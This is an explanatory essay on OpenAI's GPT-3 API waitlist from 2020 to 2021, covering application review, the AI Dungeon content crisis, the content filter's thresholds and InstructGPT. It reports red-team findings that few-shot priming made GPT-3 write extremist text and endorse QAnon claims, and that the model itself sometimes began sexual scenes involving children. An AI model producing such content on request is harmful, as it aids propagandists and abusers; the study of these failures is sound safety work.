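# OpenAI's removal of the GPT-3 API waitlist in November 2021 and its claim of safety progress

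## Why OpenAI launched GPT-3 behind a waitlist in 2020

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that continues text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described it in May 2020 and opened it to selected customers that June. For the next seventeen months, developers had to apply for access and wait for OpenAI's approval. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waitlist for developers in supported countries, describing the change as "Wider availability made possible by safety progress" (OpenAI, 2021). Whether that claim holds depends first on why OpenAI had a waitlist.

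### A model behind an interface

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That was ten times more than any earlier model of its type. The more practical novelty was that a user could set it a task in ordinary text, by writing an instruction, perhaps a few worked examples, and then the case to complete. A user who typed some English sentences with their French translations, and then one more English sentence, would get its French translation back. With earlier models, a developer usually had to collect thousands of labelled examples and train the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning.

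Anyone who could write an example could therefore use the model for a purpose that nobody at OpenAI had considered. Brown and colleagues wrote that malicious uses are hard to foresee because they often involve using a model in a setting its makers never intended, and they listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes as possibilities. They had been watching forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and since the spring of 2019 had found little experimentation with language models and no successful deployment. They judged the threat from such people "not immediate", though more reliable models could change that. OpenAI had hardly any record of abuse to go on in 2020, so its caution rested on uncertainty about what people would do.

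OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers instead of publishing it, and offered an API that let a developer's program send text to the model and get text back. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats this as an early case of a general method of letting people use an AI system without giving them a copy. Anyone can copy a published model, retrain it and remove any safety features, and the developer cannot recall it. With an API, the developer can monitor inputs and outputs, limit each customer's use, change the rules and cut a customer off.

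Partial restrictions on published software tend to fail. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose makers worried about offensive output and so released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code could use the model without restriction, while everyone else could not use it at all. An API lets the owner allow some uses and block others. Shevlane concedes that a company selling access has a commercial interest in those decisions and may not be accountable to anyone for them. He proposes outside regulation or independent standards, neither of which applied to GPT-3 in 2020.

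### The precedent of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and automated spam. It instead released the model in four sizes over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts, starting with 117 million parameters in February, followed by 345 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. In May, OpenAI named this method "staged release", meaning that a developer releases a family of models gradually so that people have time to study the effects after each step. When it released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Size was a crude control, though. Shevlane points out that the smaller models were also worse at harmless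 tasks, and OpenAI could not monitor or withdraw any version once it was out. OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages too, but it offered the full-sized model from the start to a small group of people and then widened the group.

### The launch and its stated reasons

The API opened on 11 June 2020. It was OpenAI's first commercial product, as Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported, and its early testers included the legal technology company Casetext, the discussion site Reddit, Middlebury College and Latitude, the maker of the text game AI Dungeon. In questions and answers published with the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of releasing the model:

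- Revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and so expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used a published copy. An API would bring them within reach of smaller ones.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse. Since it could not predict what people would build, it thought it "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time.

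Only the last of these reasons relates to a waitlist, since a company that wants revenue and small customers would benefit from letting people in quickly. OpenAI gave a separate explanation for starting with a private beta, a trial open only to invited users: "we also know we can't anticipate all of the possible consequences of this technology." It named some uses it would cut off in any case, including harassment, spam, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support).

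Safety may not have been the only reason for the waitlist. Software companies commonly try new products on a small group first, and OpenAI had still not decided what to charge in late July (Axios, *Meet the AI that can write*, 2020). Demand was also heavy. OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by 22 September, when it announced a licence allowing Microsoft to use GPT-3 in its own products. Waits varied. Flowrite (2020), a start-up that got access after five days, relayed a statement to the news site ZDNet that OpenAI was being "judicious about access" while it learned what the models could do. Nothing OpenAI published at the time shows how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to an unfinished product.

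### Two gates

A developer who wanted to sell something built on GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval twice.

OpenAI controlled the use of GPT-3 in two stages, a waitlist and an application review. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) reported that developers on the waitlist could not send the model any text until OpenAI had reviewed and admitted them. Once admitted, they could build and test a product, but had to submit it to OpenAI for review before offering it to the public.

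OpenAI added the second gate, a production review, to its published rules a little later. The questions and answers of 31 July 2020, preserved in *OpenAI API* (2020), include no such review; OpenAI relied there on having "individually vetted" its users. The 18 September version describes a "mandatory production review process". OpenAI later renamed and simplified the process, and developers had to wait for approval until October 2022, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies*.

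The waitlist and application review guarded against different people. Application review mainly addressed harm by an app's customers, who might use it in ways its maker had not intended. It did little about a developer who never meant to launch anything. Such a developer could generate a few hundred fake product reviews while supposedly experimenting, then post them anywhere. OpenAI's only safeguards against this were the waitlist and, once the developer had access, its monitoring and its power to close the account.

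### What application review asked

In the September 2020 text OpenAI listed the matters it weighed in a review:

- whether it currently supported that kind of use;
- how open-ended the application was;
- how risky it was;
- what the developer planned to do about misuse;
- who the end users would be.

OpenAI called open-endedness a key factor. An application is open-ended if users can type whatever they like and get back large amounts of customized text with few restrictions. It is constrained if its design limits the input, the output, or both. OpenAI named several constraints that could make a product safer, including human review of the output, restrictions on who may use the product, filters, length limits, active monitoring and confinement to one topic. In an example Shevlane cites from OpenAI's documentation, the company did not want general-purpose chatbots, but a chatbot that answered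 only mathematics questions would probably be acceptable.

Two products, one real and one hypothetical, show how the questions worked. Viable, one of the customers in OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), used GPT-3 to turn surveys, help-desk tickets, chat logs and reviews into a short summary of customers' complaints. The hypothetical product is a website where any visitor types an opening line and GPT-3 writes the story.

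Viable's task is fixed and its material comes from a business's own records. If a summary is wrong, a product team may fix the wrong thing in its checkout page. The end users are staff at client companies, whom Viable can identify, and a cap on output length makes the tool much less useful to spammers. The story site is riskier in nearly every respect. Its visitors, who may be anonymous, can ask for a "story" that is really propaganda or a smear of a named person, and the site's purpose is too broad to rule such requests out. Its developer would need filters, length limits, monitoring and a way to ban people, and would have to convince OpenAI that they worked.

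OpenAI did allow fiction, however. The post that features Viable also features Fable Studio, which used GPT-3 to write dialogue for Lucy, a character from a virtual-reality film. People could talk to Lucy freely, but she was a single character in a setting her makers had designed. Developers could add more constraints to get a risky idea approved.

OpenAI set out its view of particular uses in its use case guidelines, later called usage guidelines. According to Shevlane, these sorted uses into the generally safe, such as pulling keywords from a passage, the forbidden, such as spam, and those that OpenAI would judge case by case, such as writing social media posts. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, lists a program that answered questions only from a file its developer had supplied as "Almost-always approvable". One developer, in the forum thread *ASR Output Punctuation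 and Summarization*, quoted a rule that OpenAI generally did not approve summarisers that let users submit any content they wished. Another, in *Confused with the use case guideline*, quoted an exception that OpenAI sometimes made if the input was no longer than a paragraph of 150 tokens (word fragments used to measure text length) and the developer ran OpenAI's content filter over the results.

OpenAI relied largely on applicants for the evidence in its reviews. On its Pre-Launch Review Request form, it asked for a product description of at most five lines, the maximum input and output lengths, the intended users and the measures against misuse. It also asked for a video of the product in use, including at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input, so that reviewers could see how the product responded. OpenAI typically answered within two business days. In *Successful Pre-launch Review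 Request examples?*, a developer named jkane asked whether safety mattered more than originality. An OpenAI employee confirmed that safety was the review's main purpose and added that the company tried to explain its refusals so that developers could amend their products.

This kind of review can catch a careless design but is less likely to catch a developer who describes one product and runs another, so OpenAI also needed to watch products after launch. By March 2021 it was monitoring for misuse and running its own tests for weaknesses in applications.

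### What OpenAI hoped to learn

OpenAI described the restricted period as both a precaution and a way to learn. It wanted to see what went wrong when customers used the models for real work. It planned to use that experience to refine its categories of use, so that it could support more applications and draw finer distinctions among the worrying ones. It also expected to learn from the API how to deploy later, more powerful systems safely. Peter Welinder, its vice-president for products and partnerships, gave Axios the same reasoning in 2021: "We can start when the stakes are low in some sense."

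OpenAI expected to learn partly from outside researchers, and its academic access programme let them use GPT-3 to study the model's harms. Tens of thousands applied. By September 2020 OpenAI had admitted a very limited number, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Its first partners were the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a study of how language models end up producing rude or disrespectful text, used the 175-billion-parameter model through the API alongside four smaller models.

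The Middlebury work bears more directly on the waitlist. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) tested how well the model could write extremist material. They had needed ten to twelve hours of extra training to get convincing manifestos from GPT-2, and could get only manifestos, whereas GPT-3 needed just a few lines of example text. When they asked GPT-3, without any examples, whether the figure behind the QAnon conspiracy theory was a military intelligence official, it answered that there was no evidence for this. It answered yes after they gave it three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view.

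McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventative measures "strong" and saw copycat models without safeguards as the greater danger. Their experiments measured what GPT-3 would write for an approved user, but not how hard it would be for an extremist to get approved. The model itself did little to prevent misuse, so protection depended mostly on how OpenAI screened applicants and monitored them after approval.

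OpenAI never published criteria for ending the waitlist. Neither version of its launch post contains any, nor do its announcements of September 2020 and March 2021. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described a free two-month private beta, but that time limit had no safety condition attached. By contrast, when OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May 2019, it listed the factors it had considered, including how easily people could use each model size to produce coherent text, how soon others might build an equivalent, and what evidence it had of real-world use. It gave no comparable list for opening up GPT-3, so the "safety progress" of November 2021 had no earlier target to meet.

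## What OpenAI learned while access was restricted

OpenAI had hoped to learn from its customers, and by the spring of 2021 it had many. On 25 March it reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, that tens of thousands of developers were building on the API, and that the model was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI had roughly 180 employees at the end of 2020, too few to check all of this output by eye. Reading one day's output would have taken about 37,500 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours.

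It therefore relied on software to find misuse. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with OpenAI staff. One employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, wanted technology to do 95% of this work. Cameron gave the example of a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, which OpenAI had built to identify political writing. It could help OpenAI tell whether someone was using GPT-3 to write propaganda for a US presidential election.

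### The dispute over launching early

Some OpenAI staff seem to have thought that the company opened the API too soon. Steven Adler, who joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, gave the clearest account of the dispute in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Within about a week of his arrival, his manager told him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic. As Adler understood it, they had no objection in principle to selling AI, but thought OpenAI "did this before it ought to have", partly because it lacked the technical means to govern how people used the model, and partly because of open questions about AI's proper role in society. Most of the argument took place before he joined, and he warned that he had it "secondhand and refracted in a bunch of ways."

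Public statements by the people who left do little to confirm this. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei was leaving, in a post that described the API as a way to "safely access" AI models. Amodei later told Fortune (2023) that his group had held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues: that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that they also needed safety work because computing power alone would not give them values. According to Business Today (2026), he left because he and OpenAI's leaders had different visions and he did not trust them. Those reasons are compatible with Adler's account, but they don't include a complaint about the launch date. Shevlane noted in 2022 that the group had not criticised OpenAI publicly, but that onlookers blamed the company's commercial incentives, usually citing the API as an example.

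Later reporting comes closer to Adler's version. According to SuperSummary's study guide to Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, safety staff worried before the launch about GPT-3's skill at writing code and kept asking for tighter controls afterwards, but their superiors largely overruled them. A 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by To Vima, describes a parting memo in which Amodei contrasted "market" companies such as OpenAI with "public-good" companies that do safety research, and recommended a mix of 75% public good and 25% market. The report also traces the split to quarrels over power and credit. The disagreement over commercial priorities was real, then, but it is still uncertain how much of it concerned the timing of the API.

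When Adler arrived at OpenAI, six months after the launch, he found that it had rules on which applications developers could build but no policy on what text they could generate. Its early content filter was "really, really inaccurate", he said, although it was the best the company had. The filter's inaccuracy supports the complaint about missing technical means, whoever made it. A text game soon exposed both the lack of a text policy and the weakness of the filter.

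### AI Dungeon

In Latitude's game AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using GPT-2, which anyone could download by then. Some players quickly discovered that it wrote sexual scenes fluently, according to WIRED's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), and in the game's early months players posted warnings that it sometimes included children in those scenes.

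OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020, and Latitude's game, AI Dungeon, began using it in July, before OpenAI's published rules mentioned a production review. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude. It also used AI Dungeon in its marketing as an example of what GPT-3 could do. Few products could have been more open-ended by the standard OpenAI published in September 2020. Nick Walton, Latitude's chief executive, told Utah Business in February 2021 that the company was working on ways to constrain the sexual content but would rather help players avoid unwanted material than "clamp down on things".

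OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to generate sexual stories about children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was "not the future for AI that any of us want."

Latitude gives a different account of how the affair began. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company writes that it learned in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories, and that it was the one to raise the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid them, which Latitude supported. Latitude could either build its own filter in a very short time or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut it down, so it rushed out its own filter. Adler's recollection that OpenAI had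 no content policy the previous December makes it plausible that the rule was new, though Utah Business reported that the stories already violated OpenAI's terms of service.

The filter went live on 26 April without notice to players and produced many false positives, harmless text that a filter marks as harmful. Players complained that they could not mention an "8-year-old laptop". In VICE's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the game blocked a scene in which a mother hugged her children goodbye before work. Other players posted screenshots of stories that the filter should have caught but didn't. Latitude's software also banned some people by mistake, and its staff of about 20 read private stories that the software had flagged. Within three weeks the game's rating in Google's app store had fallen to 2.6, from a peak of 4.8.

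The reaction was so strong partly because many of the stories people wrote with the game were private and sexual. A player known as AetherDevSecOps had found a security flaw that exposed every story, and published an analysis in the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021). The analysis covered 188,000 adventures that players had started over four days in April, with no more than five from any one player. In 31.4% of them, the player had typed at least one word with only a sexual meaning. Including words that are sometimes innocent raised the share to 46.3%. AetherDevSecOps considered both figures lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. Latitude confirmed the breach in AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability*.

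These percentages describe adult content in general. The analysis did not count stories about children, so it cannot show how common they were. It also excluded the model's text, so it cannot show whether players or the model began the sexual scenes.

Latitude partly blamed the models. Players found unsafe material in the text Latitude had used to fine-tune its version. The company removed the material and trained a new model, then concluded that OpenAI's base model contained unsafe data too. It said some players had lost their accounts over passages they had not written. Latitude had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, agrees that the models were partly responsible. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of his 2025 New York Times essay, he says that players initiated some of the sexual fantasies, including those involving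 children, and that "the AI itself" started others.

OpenAI ended the exemption and made Latitude use its filter, which blocked too much. In August 2021 the companies agreed on a compromise, and Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* quotes Latitude's announcement of it. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, one of Latitude's own models would respond instead of GPT-3, so the player could carry on. Latitude also stopped reading private stories that month. Other players had started looking for alternatives months earlier. Within days of Latitude's first announcement about its filter in April, NovelAI, a rival project based on a freely available model called GPT-Neo, had gained more than 6,000 members on its chat server, although it had no product yet. OpenAI had no way to monitor or restrict what they would do with NovelAI.

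### The limits of approving customers one by one

OpenAI could make Latitude change the game quickly because Latitude was a known customer that depended on OpenAI's servers. But OpenAI learned very little about the game's 20,000 or more daily players by approving Latitude. It learned of the stories about nine months after the game moved to GPT-3, and said it found them through monitoring. Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, said the company had been "ahead of the curve" in monitoring political content but was "somewhat surprised by" AI Dungeon. Players had been describing the problem in public since the GPT-2 version.

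Individual approval also let OpenAI make exceptions for customers it favoured. It waived its filters for Latitude, a prominent customer whose product needed close supervision. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well the standard safeguards worked, but it suggests that a careful rule is of little use if the company can waive it for a favoured customer.

A more basic weakness of the waitlist was that people with access could share it. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access, found a doctoral student who was willing to run his prompts. Porr supplied a title, a short summary and the opening sentences of a self-help article, chose among five to ten versions that GPT-3 produced, and published the result with very little editing. He did this about once a day for two weeks, without telling readers that a machine had written the posts. One reached the top of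 Hacker News, a popular technology forum. Porr told Shevlane that he stopped by choice and that OpenAI had not intervened. A filter would not have flagged the text, because the deception lay in where he published it and what he didn't tell readers.

### Outside tests of disinformation

Porr's experiment resembled the misuse that had worried OpenAI most, the mass production of misleading text. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received free early access, studied that danger more systematically. For *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in 2021, CSET tested GPT-3 on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 needed little human help to write many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial. It also did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a different worldview, though that test was small.

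CSET's researchers also selected messages that GPT-3 had written about sanctions on China and showed them to survey respondents. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled after they read five short messages. Because people selected the messages, the result reflects what GPT-3 can do with human help, and the change in survey answers may not last. CSET nevertheless considered its results a low estimate of what a government with more money and fewer scruples could do.

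The Middlebury study of extremist writing is less quantitative. McGuffie and Newhouse did not report how often GPT-3 succeeded across a fixed set of prompts, but they got it to continue threads from a neo-Nazi forum in several distinct voices and to write antisemitic text in Russian from English instructions. They took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt, rather than selecting them from many attempts.

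These experiments established that GPT-3 could help a propagandist. Only records of real use could show how many people were trying.

### OpenAI's account of March 2022

Four months after removing the waitlist, OpenAI described what it had seen in those records. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which Adler co-wrote, reports that the company had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection systems mainly around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content, but other kinds of misuse turned out to be more prominent than it had anticipated, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

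This could mean that few people used GPT-3 for disinformation, or that OpenAI was worse at finding those who did. A competent political message is harder to spot than an advertisement for a miracle cure because it may look like anyone's opinion. Porr's posts went unnoticed for much the same reason. But OpenAI had been watching political content especially closely, so a large and clumsy campaign would probably have appeared in its records.

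OpenAI originally limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. It then let a small number of customers generate longer text in a pilot, and found that the limits "had little effect on policy violations". It came to think that short posts might be the greater risk, since they can amplify misleading material or draw attention to it. OpenAI had recommended length limits to developers in 2020, and they ruled out some legitimate products, so the finding gave it a reason to relax them without an obvious loss of safety.

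Academic benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, had also worked poorly for OpenAI. Some covered a single narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although customers were using GPT-3 to write, and the test prompts often differed from those of real users. The tests could also miss erotic content, which OpenAI had found was associated with misuse. The company developed its own tests and classifiers in response.

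OpenAI could hardly have learned some of this without customers. Laboratory tests would not have revealed what mix of spam, abuse and propaganda real users would attempt, and the pilot on output length needed real products with real users. Customers also found abilities that OpenAI had missed. Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI's researchers had tried to make GPT-3 write software, and users then got much better code by designing better prompts.

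OpenAI could have learned other lessons without a commercial launch. It admitted that it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic text from the training data less aggressively than it could have. OpenAI made that choice before it had any customers, and it supports Latitude's complaint about the base model. The company also admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some misuse where it lacked a clear policy. Adler recalls months of debate after the AI Dungeon affair before OpenAI prohibited erotic uses. OpenAI could have had that debate before giving the storytelling game access to GPT-3, since the game's history was public.

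The greatest weakness of the 2022 account is its lack of numbers. OpenAI did not define an "actor". If it meant developers, a few hundred among tens of thousands would be roughly one in a hundred. If it also counted the people using developers' products, the proportion would be far smaller. OpenAI also did not break the total down by type of misuse, say how long the actors had operated before it stopped them, or estimate how many it had missed.

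That last figure matters most for the decision to end the waitlist, which OpenAI attributed in the same post to growing confidence that it could detect and respond to misuse. The number of people it caught cannot justify that confidence without some idea of how many it missed. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents later that year.

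## The November 2021 announcement and the safeguards it cited

OpenAI removed the waitlist on 18 November 2021, writing that "progress with safeguards" had made the change possible. It named three improvements from the past year: models that followed instructions better, a more truthful way of answering questions, and a free content filter. At the time, it published no figures on misuse and no measure of how well its safeguards worked.

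The waitlist had let OpenAI look at developers before they could use GPT-3. Without it, OpenAI needed some other protection against developers it knew nothing about. The three improvements provided little of this protection, and more of it came from OpenAI's monitoring, which the company mentioned only briefly.

### What changed and what stayed

From that day, developers in supported countries could sign up and start using GPT-3 immediately. Liam Porr, who had needed a doctoral student's access for his 2020 blog experiment, could now have opened his own account. Developers still had to pass application review before launching a product, and OpenAI still monitored for misuse.

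Axios reported that production-scale applications would still need approval, but IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* said it was unclear whether OpenAI would continue to review each project. OpenAI had not responded to IT Pro by publication. The headline also seems to confuse GPT-3 with GPT-2, the model that OpenAI withheld in 2019 over fears of fake news.

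OpenAI had also made GPT-3 easier for newcomers to use by improving the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, and adding a library with dozens of example prompts. It expected to keep simplifying the process for developers and to allow more kinds of product as its safeguards improved.

### The content guidelines

Three days before the announcement, according to the change log in OpenAI's usage policies, the company added content guidelines to its rules. Its existing rules mainly covered the kinds of application that developers could build. The new ones covered the text itself. OpenAI prohibited users from knowingly generating, or knowingly letting others generate, nine categories of content:

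- **Hate:** content that expresses, incites or promotes hatred based on identity.
- **Harassment:** threats, bullying and similar abuse aimed at a particular person.
- **Violence:** text that encourages or glorifies violence, or takes pleasure in people's suffering or humiliation.
- **Self-harm:** content that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders.
- **Adult:** sexually arousing material and promotion of sexual services, except sex education and wellness.
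- **Political:** campaign material and other attempts to influence the political process.
- **Spam:** unsolicited bulk content.
- **Deception:** false or misleading content, such as fraud and disinformation.
- **Malware:** attempts to generate ransomware, viruses and other harmful software.

OpenAI presented the list as a clarification, since its policies had always prohibited uses that conflicted with its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. But by Adler's account, OpenAI had no content policy at the end of 2020, so developers had long worked from general principles without a published list of forbidden text.

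OpenAI banned adult content because its system was "not currently able to reliably discern harmful from acceptable use." It had faced this problem with AI Dungeon, where some players wrote ordinary sexual fiction and others wrote sexual stories about children. A total ban made the rule simpler but also forbade harmless work. OpenAI said it was testing filters for specific categories with some customers and intended to allow acceptable uses in some categories as its system improved.

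Several of the other bans were hard to enforce by reading the text, as Porr's posts had shown. For example, a polite sales email is spam only if someone sends it to thousands of strangers. In March 2022, OpenAI listed classifiers it had developed for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, which match the first five categories. It listed none for political content, spam, deception or malware. However, it gave the list only as examples, and an employee had told Shevlane about a classifier for political writing.

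### How the content filter worked

The filter labelled a piece of text 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. It also returned a log probability, the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that label. A log probability of 0 means complete certainty, and more negative numbers mean less confidence.

When the filter labeled text 2, meaning unsafe, OpenAI's sample code kept that label if its log probability was at least −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70%. Below that threshold, the code replaced the 2 with whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable, or kept the 2 if it had no probability for either. It also treated any unexpected output as unsafe.

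In *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, a developer named Osho described a harmless output that met this threshold. Osho had used GPT-3 to generate animal names, and the output listed a bee, a mouse, a duck and others, followed by a remark about Japanese words for animals. The filter returned a 2 with a log probability of −0.35437, just above the −0.355 threshold, so the code kept the label. In ordinary probabilities, the two values are 70.16% and 70.12%.

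People on OpenAI's forum found the rule confusing. A respondent named joey told Osho that the list was "good to go" because its log probability was above the threshold. Another user pointed out that this was backwards, and the sample code supports the correction. A developer who followed joey's advice would have published the text that the filter flagged as unsafe with the highest confidence, and regenerated the text it flagged with lower confidence.

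Joey seems to have been answering on OpenAI's behalf. When Giada asked for details in *How does the content filter work*, including how often users' feedback agreed with the filter, someone named Joey replied that "we aim to improve the content filter over time". He said it was built to "err on the side of caution" but gave no percentages. A filter designed that way will produce false positives, so Osho's result is unsurprising. One list of animals cannot show how common such mistakes were, or how much harmful text the filter missed.

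When Adler called the filter "really, really inaccurate," he was describing it as it was around December 2020, almost a year before the announcement. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one of his first projects was to recalibrate its thresholds, which improved compliance with OpenAI's policies and made the models more usable. He later worked on a new content filter and then on the moderation endpoint that replaced it.

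The filter had therefore probably improved by November 2021, but recalibration can only improve the balance between blocking harmless text and passing harmful text. If OpenAI had raised the threshold from 70% to 80%, for example, Osho's list would have passed, but so would any harmful text that the filter scored at 75%. Telling harmful text from harmless text more accurately takes a better classifier, and OpenAI published no comparison of the old and new versions. In March 2022 it still described classifying individual outputs reliably as "difficult".

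A more accurate filter would still have been a poor substitute for the waitlist. Adler explained that developers had to build the filter into their own products and generate a new response when it flagged the first. This helped honest developers whose customers might misuse a product, but a dishonest developer who was only experimenting could ignore the label. OpenAI could catch that developer only by checking the text, and Axios reported that OpenAI had built automated tools to identify problematic output.

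### Models that followed instructions

The original GPT-3 continued text, which is not always what a user wants. In one test, researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog travelling through time to ancient Greece. It replied with more story assignments, as if the request were one item on a worksheet, while an instruct model began telling the story.

OpenAI published its main evidence for these models four months after removing the waitlist. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how they had turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors:

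1. Contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the models' responses to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives a higher score to a response that people are likely to prefer.
3. The researchers trained the language model further to produce responses that the reward model scored highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

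Most of the prompts came from people using earlier instruct models in the Playground. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to write prompts for the first instruct models. They based some of these on uses that developers had described in their waitlist applications. The applications therefore helped train the instruct models, a safeguard that OpenAI later gave as one reason for ending the waitlist.

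Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's output to that of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They still made simple mistakes, such as accepting a false premise. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several possible reasons.

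The results on harmful text were weaker:

- When the prompt asked for respectful output, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic responses than GPT-3. Without that request it did no better.
- When the prompt asked for toxic output, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.
- InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.
- Nor did it produce significantly less sexual or violent content, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), though such content was equally rare from both models.

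These results follow from the training, because Ouyang and colleagues had told contractors producing training data to put helpfulness to the user first, even if a request might be harmful. They acknowledged that making models "better at following user intentions also makes them easier to misuse." The instruct models reduced accidents for people with good intentions, such as a shop whose chatbot might otherwise invent a returns policy, but they also followed instructions better for someone writing propaganda.

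The models on the API in November 2021 were probably not the ones that produced these results. OpenAI had released an early instruct model in January 2021, trained only on written demonstrations. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on 27 January 2022, more than two months after the waitlist ended. It noted then that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method" from the one it had just described.

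*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, corrected a common belief that OpenAI had trained the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. A commenter explained that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations and on model responses that contractors had rated seven out of seven. *GPT3.5, InstructGPT和ChatGPT的关系*, an article on the Chinese programming site CSDN, reproduces a list of OpenAI's models that gives the same method for text-davinci-001. The list includes only a later model, text-davinci-003, under reinforcement learning.

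Ouyang and colleagues tested something closer to the early API model, a version of GPT-3 that had gone through only the first of their three training steps. Contractors preferred its responses to GPT-3's, but not to those of the finished InstructGPT. In the toxicity test, it was the least toxic model, but its responses there also fitted the prompts worst and contractors liked them least, so it may have avoided toxic text partly by writing very little. It is still an imperfect stand-in for the early API model, which had learned from only some of the demonstrations.

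### Answers from a supplied document

OpenAI's third improvement was a set of API endpoints that developers' programs could call to answer questions. VentureBeat explained that developers could supply reference material, such as product documentation, for GPT-3 to base its answers on. If a software company supplied its manual, a customer asking how to reset a password would be more likely to get the manual's answer than a plausible but invented one.

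This was useful against honest mistakes, though OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much more truthful the answers were. It did not protect against developers who wanted false answers, because the developers chose the documents.

### The evidence on misuse

The best public evidence for opening access was a statement by OpenAI's Peter Welinder, who told Axios in an interview that the rate of misuse the company had identified had "been really, really low." He did not give the rate or say how OpenAI had calculated it.

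Even an accurate figure would have described only people who had been through the waitlist, and they were not a random sample of developers. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the waitlist had started with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks. People who expected OpenAI to reject them may never have applied, and they could now sign up. But OpenAI had admitted tens of thousands of developers by then, far more than its staff could have known personally. A low rate in a group that large was some reason to expect that opening access further would not lead to widespread abuse.

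In March 2022, OpenAI said more specifically that it had ended the waitlist after gaining "more confidence in our ability to effectively detect and respond to misuse." The November announcement had mentioned monitoring, but only after the instruct models, the question-answering endpoints and the filter. The later explanation makes more sense, because OpenAI has less need to investigate every applicant beforehand if it can quickly identify a spammer and close the account.

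OpenAI also described limits on how much text customers could generate and how fast, which it used partly to curb spam and misleading content. Such limits suit open sign-up because they restrict the damage a stranger can do before anyone notices, so they would have been a stronger argument in November than a question-answering tool. But their value depended on how quickly OpenAI noticed misuse and how easily a banned user could open another account, and OpenAI published nothing on either.

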